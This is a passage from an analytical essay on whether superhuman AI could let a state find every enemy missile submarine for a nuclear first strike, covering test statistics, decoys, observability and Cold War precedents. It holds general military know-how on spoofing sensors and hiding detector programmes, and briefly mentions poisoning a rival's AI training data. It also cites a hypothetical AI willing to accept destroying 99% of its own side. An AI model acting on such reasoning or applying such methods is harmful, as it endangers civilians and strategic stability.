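*Conservative Bayesian inference*, the method that Salako and Zhao use, can show how many fewer. The assessor states how likely the system is to meet a demanding target, and the method makes the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that statement. For example, a theory might predict that the detector misses only one submarine in 10,000. If the theory is wrong, the hardest case to rule out is a detector that falls just short of the 99% needed for five boats. The number of perfect trials needed to become 95% confident then depends on how much the assessor trusted the theory beforehand:

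| Confidence in the theory before the trials | Trials without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 510 |
| 50% | about 290 |
| 90% | about 74 |
| 95% | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that relatively high confidence at the start could reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount. The danger, shown in the last row of the table, is that an assessor who starts out confident enough doesn't have to test anything. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions made beforehand. The physicists behind Castle Bravo would probably have expressed high confidence in their predicted yield, which was far too low.

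When the mechanism is well understood, theory can replace many trials. If a navy has measured the surface shift for submarines at depths of 100 and 200 metres, and it weakens with depth as calculated, the navy has little reason to test at 150 metres.

Even a perfect calculation from the same theory can't predict how many of the five boats will be hovering on the day of the attack, because that depends on their captains. A hovering boat doesn't shift the surface at all. The captains' behaviour on past patrols is a weak guide, because the boats' owner may give different orders in a crisis.

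### Decoys and deliberate confusion

Stefanick thinks uncertainty will protect missile submarines even as sensors improve. He shows how much uncertainty remains without deception in an example where ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines. Each missile submarine is in a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the Americans already know these areas. Their sensors work perfectly out to 10 kilometres and never raise a false alarm.

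After 180 days, the hunters have a 95% chance of having found any particular boat, but only a 77% chance of having found all five. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10%. Progress slows over time because the targets keep moving into water the hunters have already searched. By the same calculation, reaching a 95% chance of finding all five would take more than nine months. A satellite that could watch all five areas at once would avoid this problem, though its owner would still have to deal with deception.

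A submarine's owner can add false information at every stage of a search. It can fool sonar by playing a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia advertises an uncrewed vehicle called Surrogat, which can imitate a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometres. Lidar looks for objects under water with a laser, and even a fairly weak light aimed at the satellite carrying it could hide the real signal or create a false one. Jammers can also put false targets into radar images, but their operators need to know very accurately where the radar is. Making a magnetometer more sensitive would also make it easier to fool with magnetic decoys.

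Tracking programs may then connect unrelated false alarms into a plausible route. Stefanick points out that these false tracks look the same as real ones and can multiply quickly. Above a certain density of false alarms, which depends on the system, a program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A superhuman AI would face the same limit if the sensors recorded nothing that distinguished real tracks from false ones.

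AI can also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that it could strengthen deception and act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

These arguments are weaker against a secret detector that uses new sensing physics. The submarines' owner can't deliberately imitate a signature it doesn't know about, and a loudspeaker won't trigger a sensor that measures the sea surface. Some signatures are also hard to copy. For example, a small vehicle just below the surface could raise the water by 4 millimetres, but not across a couple of hundred metres. So the detector might work very well until the owner discovered what it measures, or changed its submarines' habits for some other reason.

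Even imperfect decoys would take away one of the attacker's best checks on whether it has found every submarine. If port images show that five boats are at sea and the detector has five steady contacts, the attacker has good reason to think it has found them all. With 25 contacts, it can't tell whether they are five submarines and 20 decoys or four submarines and 21 decoys, so it could attack all 25 and still miss a submarine.

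### A strike nobody can rehearse

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this problem with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Lalwani imagined advisers telling the president that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. She doubted that the president would simply accept this, since nobody can test such an ability in advance. The AI would also have to be certain that no countermeasure had deceived it.

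Winter-Levy added that the attacker would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons because of that belief. The weapons would have to destroy silos and missile trucks as well as submarines. If the attacker also wanted to disable the opponent's command networks, it couldn't test its malware on them, because the test might look like the start of an attack. It would have to test it on a model of those networks, which could be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some very secret systems.

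An attacker can rehearse more of a first strike than the argument suggests. On any ordinary day, it can record where the detector places every foreign submarine, seal the list and check it later against port images, as LIGO's scientists checked their secret injections. It can also test its missiles separately. But it can't rehearse the opponent's response to warning signs, or learn whether the whole operation works when every part has to succeed within minutes.

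History also suggests that leaders may hold back. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did but chose not to use that advantage to attack. American leaders didn't want to start another war, and they doubted that the public would tolerate it.

### Settling for less than certainty

Supporters of *damage limitation*, which has long been US government policy, would not demand such high detection probabilities. They think it is worth destroying as many of an opponent's weapons as possible, even if some survive. As Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours, they see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing 20. Most academics in the field think the surviving weapons would do so much harm that destroying 90% of them would matter little.

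A team needs only 14 trials without a miss to show that a detector finds at least 80% of submarines, compared with about 290 to show that it finds at least 99%. A navy could run those 14 trials in a week or two if it could find enough independent conditions to test in.

This approach is poorly suited to submarines, though, because each one carries so many weapons. An attacker with an 80% chance of finding each of five boats would miss one on average, and Winter-Levy says a single boat could carry as many as 200 warheads. That would be enough to destroy 20 cities several times over.

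*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the stronger a country's missile defences are, the less thorough its first strike has to be. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce, which might make tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit affordable. If they stopped 95% of the 200 warheads, ten would still get through.

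They might do worse than that against a submarine, which can launch all its missiles from almost the same spot within minutes. Interceptors in orbit are spread around the Earth, so only a few are near any one place at a given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The essay concludes that a large lead in AI might make a successful first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

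Attackers would differ in how much risk they accept. A commenter on the essay suggests that an AI could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the survivors could rebuild from backups. The author agrees that anyone who can tolerate more damage needs a smaller advantage before attacking, and thinks that an authoritarian government might have fewer qualms than a democratic one. A leader who believed that nuclear war was about to start anyway might also settle for much less than 95%.

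A leader might also come to trust an AI because of its track record. If it had made 1,000 checkable predictions without an error, its error rate would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the same formula. This applies only to more predictions of the same kind, and few of the earlier ones would have concerned an opponent trying to deceive the AI. But leaders don't always reason this carefully. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because intelligence agencies had confidently reported weapons that didn't exist. So the need for 290 trials may not stop a reckless government, even if it restrains a careful one.

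The target would also have to judge how well the detector works, with far less information than its owner has. If the detector has an 80% chance of finding each of five boats, the target has a one in three chance of losing them all at once. The target might find that risk intolerable even if an attacker would reject the odds as hopeless. Pimpale argues that merely believing AI may weaken their deterrents would give major powers reasons to build more weapons and rely more on launching them on warning.

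## Which steps the target state could observe

A government whose submarines are at risk would want to learn about a new detector while its rival was still building it. It would have to see the activity, recognise its purpose, and do both in time to respond. Each of these can fail separately. A satellite may photograph a research ship whose purpose nobody understands, or an analyst may work out the purpose a year after the rival has finished the detector.

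The time a state needs depends on how it responds. A navy can order deeper patrols within days or weeks, but building stealthier submarines takes decades.

The table applies these questions to a target with good satellites and competent spies. The answers are rough judgements.

| Work | Could the target see it? | Could it recognise the purpose? | Would it have time to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
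| Computation | The datacentre, but not the calculation | Only through a spy or a hacked computer | Probably years |
| Searching archives | Hardly ever, if the rival already has the data | Only through a spy or a hacked computer | Perhaps none, if existing sensors can do the detecting |
| Laboratory work | Partly, from purchases, hiring and publications | Sometimes, from the researchers' specialities | Usually years |
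| Trials in home waters | Ships and aircraft, but rarely the submarine | With difficulty, because trials resemble exercises | Months to years |
| Following foreign submarines | Sometimes, if a crew notices | Rarely, because navies do this anyway | Months to years |
| Fielding sensors | New satellites and drones, but not new software | Often for radars and lasers, less often for cameras | Depends on how fast the rival can build |

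The target state could photograph a datacentre, but the images wouldn't show whether its AI was studying submarine wakes or designing medicines. Developing a new sensor used to require specialists who had already published, so a rival could notice when their papers stopped appearing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A superhuman AI scientist would have no earlier papers, so there would be no similar gap to notice, and its project might employ only a few technicians.

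The target state could see the ships and aircraft used in a test, but often couldn't tell what they were doing. A patrol aircraft testing a new sensor over its own navy's submarine looks like it is on a training flight. Navies also routinely follow foreign submarines, so a captain who notices being followed can't tell whether the follower is helping to test a new detection method.

### Invisible analysis and visible fleets

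The worst case for the target would be a detection method that needs no new equipment. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if a country's AI suddenly became much better at processing intelligence the country already collected, its rivals might not know. If the country instead covered the ocean in underwater sensors, its rivals would see the change and have more time to prepare.

In his view, the danger depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened states adapt. If they adapt too slowly, a window of vulnerability opens. Analysis they can't observe makes the window longer, because a state that doesn't know about the threat won't start adapting.

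Without building anything, a navy might show in complete secrecy that submarines produce a detectable effect, using its own patrol logs and a downloaded satellite archive. Fixed hydrophones are more worrying because they record continuously. Better software could start finding quieter submarines on the day the navy installed it, though only within range of the existing hydrophones.

Satellites are different, because a first strike would require imaging the same area again within about ten minutes, and today's satellites take hours to return. A radar satellite that images a strip 400 kilometres wide, like Sentinel-1 in its widest mode, covers about 1.6 million square kilometres in ten minutes. Satellites in low orbit can't stay above the patrol areas, so the fleet has to cover the whole Earth in that time. That would take more than 300 satellites, even if their strips never overlapped and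 their radars never switched off.

Pimpale proposes a fleet of this kind. A large constellation of radar satellites would search for wakes in any weather. Other satellites would carry lidar, which Pimpale says can find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface when the sky is clear. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, because the satellites would reveal their positions only temporarily. The United States already plans to build a radar constellation and launch its first satellite in 2028.

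The target state would see a fleet of radar or lidar satellites. Many countries track satellites, and these sensors must emit signals that anyone underneath can receive and measure. An analyst could record the radar's frequency and note whether it kept switching on over empty ocean.

The fleet's purpose would be less obvious because, as Pimpale points out, the same radars could find missile trucks on land. They could also watch ships, ice and floods. So the target would know that the fleet existed but not whether it could detect submarines. Still, the target would know which kind of sensor to worry about, and it could fly a similar radar over its own submarines.

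A secret fleet of infrared cameras is more plausible than a secret radar fleet because cameras transmit nothing and can be small. To distinguish features 50 metres wide from an altitude of 500 kilometres, an infrared camera needs a lens only about 12 centimetres across. A government could hide one on each of several hundred communications satellites. However, each camera would have to detect temperature differences of a few hundredths of a degree, and clouds would block its view, so the fleet would be a poor basis for an attack that requires every submarine's position at once.

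Large numbers of drones would be hard to keep secret. Winter-Levy notes that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, that most have little endurance, and that they can communicate covertly only over limited distances. Some would have to enter waters that the target state patrols. If its navy caught one, its engineers could take the sensor apart and learn what it measures.

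### What American intelligence learned about Soviet research

The United States was the target state in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was researching ways to detect American submarines. Using public and secret sources, U.S. analysts identified the 13 Soviet institutes doing this work and knew of a radar experiment on the Soviet space station. They also learned that several of the researchers had moved to submarine detection after experimenting with high-energy laser weapons in the 1970s, according to *Soviets Reportedly Step Up Research to Detect U.S. Subs* (Babcock, 1986).

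The target state could learn a lot from open publications. Science Applications International Corp. drew on 280 references to assess Soviet work on ocean radar. It found that the Soviets had excellent theorists and experimenters, and had been testing radar at sea for several years longer than the Americans, on a comparable scale. Their one apparent weakness was digital processing of the radar signals. But a reader would find this capability daunting only if they believed radar could detect a submerged submarine.

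Some of the equipment was openly visible. The Soviets launched ocean-research satellites with radars in 1983 and 1984. The first became famous for a civilian use, helping to rescue ships trapped in Arctic ice, but American analysts expected such satellites to serve mainly military purposes.

By late 1985, American intelligence agencies saw no realistic possibility that the Soviets could deploy a system in the 1990s to reliably monitor missile submarines in the open ocean. But they put the chance of a more modest system to help defend the Soviet bastions against attack submarines by the mid-1990s at 10 to 60%. That range was so wide that it could justify either ignoring the problem or spending heavily on it.

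Part of their confidence about the open ocean came from knowing how the Soviets worked. The Soviets were still experimenting with many sensors, which suggested they hadn't chosen one to develop. Once they chose, they would need at least ten years to develop a satellite system, given their usual design practices. This was a sensible way to estimate warning time, but it would be unreliable against a country whose AI had just sped up its design work.

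Analysts also tried to learn directly whether the Soviets were finding submarines. Woodward and Babcock (1985), in *CIA Studies Sub Vulnerability*, describe a report by Air Force staff at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The staff had read messages from Soviet patrol aircraft and concluded that the Soviets could find some American submarines, perhaps by detecting changes on the sea surface with radar. The agency later withdrew the report. One source said the agency had discovered that the messages were part of a deception, while another blamed pressure from the Navy.

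If the messages included positions, the Navy could have checked them against its submarines' logs. A Soviet crew that was bluffing would have been right no more often than chance, unless it had the positions from a spy such as Walker. This would have been a much better test than arguing about whether the messages sounded genuine, but the newspaper's sources don't mention such a comparison.

### The study Congress ordered

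The disagreement led Congress to secretly set aside at least $10 million in 1984 for an independent study by the CIA. The work began early in 1985 under Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, and Congress wanted an answer within 18 months. Woodward and Babcock report that the Navy had already modelled the problem on computers. The intelligence agencies had concluded from that work that the Soviets could not be using surface waves to find submarines. The CIA dissented because it thought the Navy's studies weren't thorough enough.

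According to Babcock, the CIA assembled a group of 60 people, with four subcommittees, to examine whether radar in space could detect the small changes that a submerged submarine makes on the sea surface. The group could not rule this out because of scientific uncertainties, and recommended more research.

Several participants doubted that the study was independent, because Navy staff and contractors were working on it. At least three researchers complained that a draft played down the uncertainties. The Navy replied that it had fully supported the study and even provided the raw data from its exercises.

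The Navy suspected its critics' motives too. The Air Force wanted money for its new MX missile, and members of Congress often argued that the country didn't need the MX because its submarines were safe. Admiral Kinnaird McKee, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion office, told a House subcommittee that the ocean "turns transparent every year at budget time". But when a congressman challenged him, he agreed that the Navy should run every experiment it could, in case it had overlooked something.

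Even after the newspaper coverage, officials were unsure what to do. On the day Babcock's article appeared, the chairman of the National Intelligence Council sent it to two colleagues and asked, "Should we be concerned?" He wondered whether they needed a new intelligence estimate or could cover the matter in an existing one.

American intelligence had seen the Soviet research and recognised its purpose in time, since the Soviets were not close to a working satellite detector. But it couldn't decide whether conditions at sea would allow such a detector to work. A spy in Moscow might have reported what Soviet scientists believed, though they could have been wrong too.

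### Secrecy that held for a time

The United States also did secret research. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealthy Soviet Subs Have US Detection Experts Scurrying* reported in March 1989 that the CIA had been testing ways to find and track Soviet submarines at sea since the mid-1980s. A study that ten experts wrote for the House Armed Services Committee had disclosed the tests in a short reference, and the experts declined to elaborate when reporters asked.

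The public learned of the tests after several years, but not which sensors the CIA had used or whether they worked. The Soviet government may have known earlier, so the case shows only that such a programme can stay out of the newspapers for a few years. The CIA also didn't have to run the long series of trials that a first strike would require.

Governments sometimes reveal part of a secret on purpose. In March 1985, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, told reporters that the oceanographer Paul Scully-Power had brought back findings from a space shuttle flight. The Los Angeles Times article *Space Data May Help Hide Subs in Ocean* (1985) quotes Watkins calling the new phenomena "fantastically important" for hiding submarines. A Soviet reader could learn who had found them, on which flight, and that they were worth looking for, but not what they were.

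A good cover story can hide the purpose of work that everyone can see. In March 1968, the Soviet submarine K-129 sank about 2,500 kilometres northwest of Hawaii with three nuclear missiles aboard. The CIA spent six years preparing to lift it from a depth of 5 kilometres with a huge ship, the *Glomar Explorer*. The industrialist Howard Hughes lent his name to the project so that it would look like a commercial venture.

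In the summer of 1974, Soviet vessels watched much of the salvage operation and helicopters sometimes buzzed the ship, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub*. The Americans told the Soviets they were experimenting with deep-sea mining. They recovered part of the submarine in August, and journalists exposed the operation the next year. The naval historian Norman Polmar told KIOS (2017), a public radio station, that the Soviets had "no idea what was going on".

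The Soviets therefore saw the activity but recognised its purpose too late. The cover story was easier to believe because they had never located the wreck themselves. If they had, a ship hovering directly above it would have been much more suspicious. The operation also had to fool them for only one summer, whereas detector trials have to run through several seasons.

A detector trial, by contrast, could use an ordinary patrol aircraft, with the sensor inside its fuselage, flying over an ordinary submarine on a range the navy uses every week. Because such trials wouldn't need an unusual ship, they would probably be easier to disguise than the salvage was, even over several years.

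People who know about the programme could still reveal it. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one leak over five years is more than 99%. With 100 people it is 39%, and with 50 it is 22%. An AI that replaced most of the scientists and analysts would therefore make the secret easier to keep. But it would also store much of the secret information on computers, where one successful hack could reveal the whole programme.

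### Testing one's own submarines

The target state doesn't need to detect its rival's experiments if it can discover the same effect itself. It can run tests on its own submarines, for which it has better ground truth than anyone else. It also knows the details of their propulsors, paint and magnetism, which a rival would have to guess or measure.

The target state can also measure its own submarines at close range. A rival's magnetometer may have to detect a submarine from 500 metres away, but the target state can place one 250 metres away, where the signal is about eight times as strong. It can also tow thermometers and chemical sensors through the wake. Some effects may reach the surface only after the submarine has passed, so the measurements have to continue for some distance behind it.

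The owner also needs much less proof than an attacker. It only has to learn that an effect exists and roughly how strong it is, while a first strike might require hundreds of perfect trials.

The navy could fit this work around its patrols. If its boats make about 26 patrols a year, one day of measurements on each departure and return would provide about 52 test days in many kinds of weather. The navy could also check whether each boat's signature had changed since its last patrol.

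The SSBN Security Program already does much of this for the United States. A superhuman AI would let it consider many more effects. The owner can begin without a theory by recording everything its instruments register with and without a submarine nearby, then having the AI look for differences.

The target state's instruments might not register the effect at all, because a rival with much better AI could have discovered a new effect and invented a new sensor to measure it. The target state's best protection would be a wide range of sensitive instruments, including some with no obvious use against submarines.

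Who runs the research also affects its aims. GAO's *Navy Research* (1991) describes two American programmes on non-acoustic detection. The Navy wanted devices it could soon put on its ships and aircraft, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense paid for long-term research into the underlying science. A navy that wants to find unknown weaknesses in its submarines needs long-term research, even if that research never produces a device.

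### The Navy's 2026 request

On 2 July 2026, the US Navy office responsible for sea-based nuclear weapons asked companies and non-profit organisations to help protect the Navy's submarines, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy launches next-gen undersea security initiative*. The request covers 22 areas, including countering rivals' AI and reducing the signals that submarines and uncrewed vehicles give off.

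Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*, lists acoustic, chemical, optical, electromagnetic, radiological, hydrodynamic and cyber signals. The Navy wants prototypes that would limit how these signals arise, spread and scatter in both peace and war. The list covers nearly every kind of physical trace that earlier researchers considered, including disturbed water in a wake.

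The request is still a long way from a solution. Most of its other areas concern different dangers, such as drones attacking a submarine in port or rockets fired at missile convoys. *US Navy Seeks Industry Input for Next Generation Undersea Security Initiative* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the Navy will accept responses until July 2031 and will award the prototype work outside its traditional contracting rules. This may speed up the contracts, but it doesn't show that anyone can suppress a signature nobody has found yet.

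A rival can read the same notices and budgets, but will have the same trouble interpreting them that the Americans had with Soviet research. According to HigherGov, spending on the SSBN Security Technology Program jumped from $29.1 million in 2015 to $45.2 million in 2016, then fell to $32.9 million. It rose again from $49.2 million in 2023 to $60.3 million in 2024 and has stayed above that level. A rival can't tell from the public figures alone whether the Navy found a problem, bought an expensive instrument or started a larger programme.

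### How quickly the target could act

Once the target finds a weakness, it has to do something about it. Some replies are quick and need little knowledge of the effect:

| Reply | Rough time | What the target needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Keep more submarines at sea | Days to weeks | Nothing about the effect |
| Go deeper, slow down or change patrol areas | Days to weeks | Which change weakens the signature |
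| Build decoys or jammers | Months to years | What the sensor measures |
| Change coatings, propulsors or discharges | Years, and perhaps a decade for the whole fleet | What causes the signature |
| Build a new class of submarine | Decades | What causes the signature |

If a detector finds each submarine 80% of the time, and the misses are independent, increasing the number at sea from five to ten cuts the attacker's chance of finding them all from 33% to 11%. The country that owns the submarines could send more to sea without knowing how the detector works. It couldn't keep so many there for long, because crews need rest and reactors need maintenance. A rival might also take the sudden departures as preparation for war.

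Changing depth and speed can be even more effective. A single order to go deeper and slow down could weaken the shift in the sea surface above the hull more than tenfold. But the wrong depth or speed could make another signature easier to detect, so the owner should test the change on a few boats first.

Small fleets make testing and responding harder. Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, says the United States has 14 Ohio-class missile submarines and will replace them with at least 12 Columbia-class boats. Britain has only four missile submarines and always tries to keep one at sea, so it can't spare one for months of trials as easily as the United States can. It could use attack submarines instead, but it would have to allow for their different hulls.

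Refits take a long time even when a navy plans them well in advance. The first eight Columbia-class submarines will initially carry the current Trident missile, which the Navy plans to replace with its successor between fiscal years 2039 and 2049. A new coating might need less work than a new missile, but the navy would still have to take each boat out of service while keeping enough others at sea.

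New submarines take even longer. The US Navy is exploring the use of AI to design a stealthier attack submarine, and Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* reports that the Navy expects to start buying them in 2040. AI could shorten the design work considerably, but shipyards would still have to build the hulls and crews would have to test them.

If a rival needed six years to get from an idea to a working fleet of sensors, and only the last two years were visible, the target would have plenty of time to change its patrol orders. But if it had to refit eight boats at the pace planned for the new missiles, it would finish only one or two before the sensors were ready. A rival that could build the sensor fleet in six months might finish before the target had refitted any boats.

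Winter-Levy thinks the attacker's own institutions would cause delays too. Even if the technology changed overnight, a military would have to test it, rewrite its plans and persuade its leaders to rely on it. He also told 80,000 Hours that many responses don't require the latest technology. That could help a country with weaker AI, but it would have to recognise the danger first.

States have a mixed record of adapting. The Soviets were sometimes slow to respond when American submarines trailed theirs, though Winter-Levy says the US Navy never gained enough of an advantage for a first strike. The Soviets had time to correct their mistakes, but a state whose rival had a large lead in AI might have much less.

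Pimpale considers ways the target could reduce its rival's AI lead, such as disrupting the rival's chip supply, poisoning its training data or sabotaging its training runs. The target would have to act early, because once the lead is large enough, the rival has already trained the AI that matters. Direct attacks on datacentres could also start the war the target wants to avoid. A treaty limiting satellites or military AI research would be safer, but the leading country would have little reason to sign one that helped only the target.

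### Alarms about breakthroughs that do not exist

A government watching for a rival's secret breakthrough will sometimes get false alarms. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rival has a working new detector. Suppose also that warning signs, such as unusual ship movements and scientists changing jobs, would appear 80% of the time if it had one and 10% of the time if it didn't. If the signs appeared, the chance that the rival had the detector would still be only about 7%.

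Secrecy makes this worse because analysts rarely find out whether they were right. The withdrawn report on Soviet aircraft may have been a false alarm, or a correct warning that the Navy suppressed. A rival might also pretend to have a detector to frighten the target state into keeping its submarines near home, where the rival could find them more easily by other means.

Monitoring the rival's AI wouldn't solve the problem, because AI progress is also hard to observe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it very hard to tell when to act.

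States can count chips and watch datacentres, but Arnold points out that better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost considerably less than leading American ones and needed much less infrastructure. Analysts could also make the opposite mistake. If China were stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, American analysts might fear a surge toward superintelligence.

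Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it, or happen in many laboratories at once. Spying more aggressively could provoke a confrontation, and a spy who learns how advanced a project is may steal enough to speed up the spying state's own project. Arnold adds that states could use AI to design disinformation that hides their progress.

Finding out about a submarine detector is harder in one respect, because even a government that knew exactly how capable its rival's AI was would still have to learn what the AI had been working on and whether its predictions were correct. The AI's general scientific ability is a reason for concern, but the government couldn't infer from it whether a particular wake is detectable in the Norwegian Sea in winter.

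The problem is easier in another respect, because the target has less dangerous options than sabotage. Bombing a datacentre may start a war over a breakthrough that doesn't exist. The target could instead respond by measuring its own submarines. If the alarm is false, it will have spent some money and ship time, but it will have learned more about its boats. The measurements may also show that the alarm was false, at least for the effects its instruments can register.

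Governments can make false alarms less likely by choosing their words carefully. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani advised them to do so when they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon. An official who boasts that AI will soon make the oceans transparent may only want a larger budget, but a foreign navy that has just noticed several new radar satellites could easily believe the boast.
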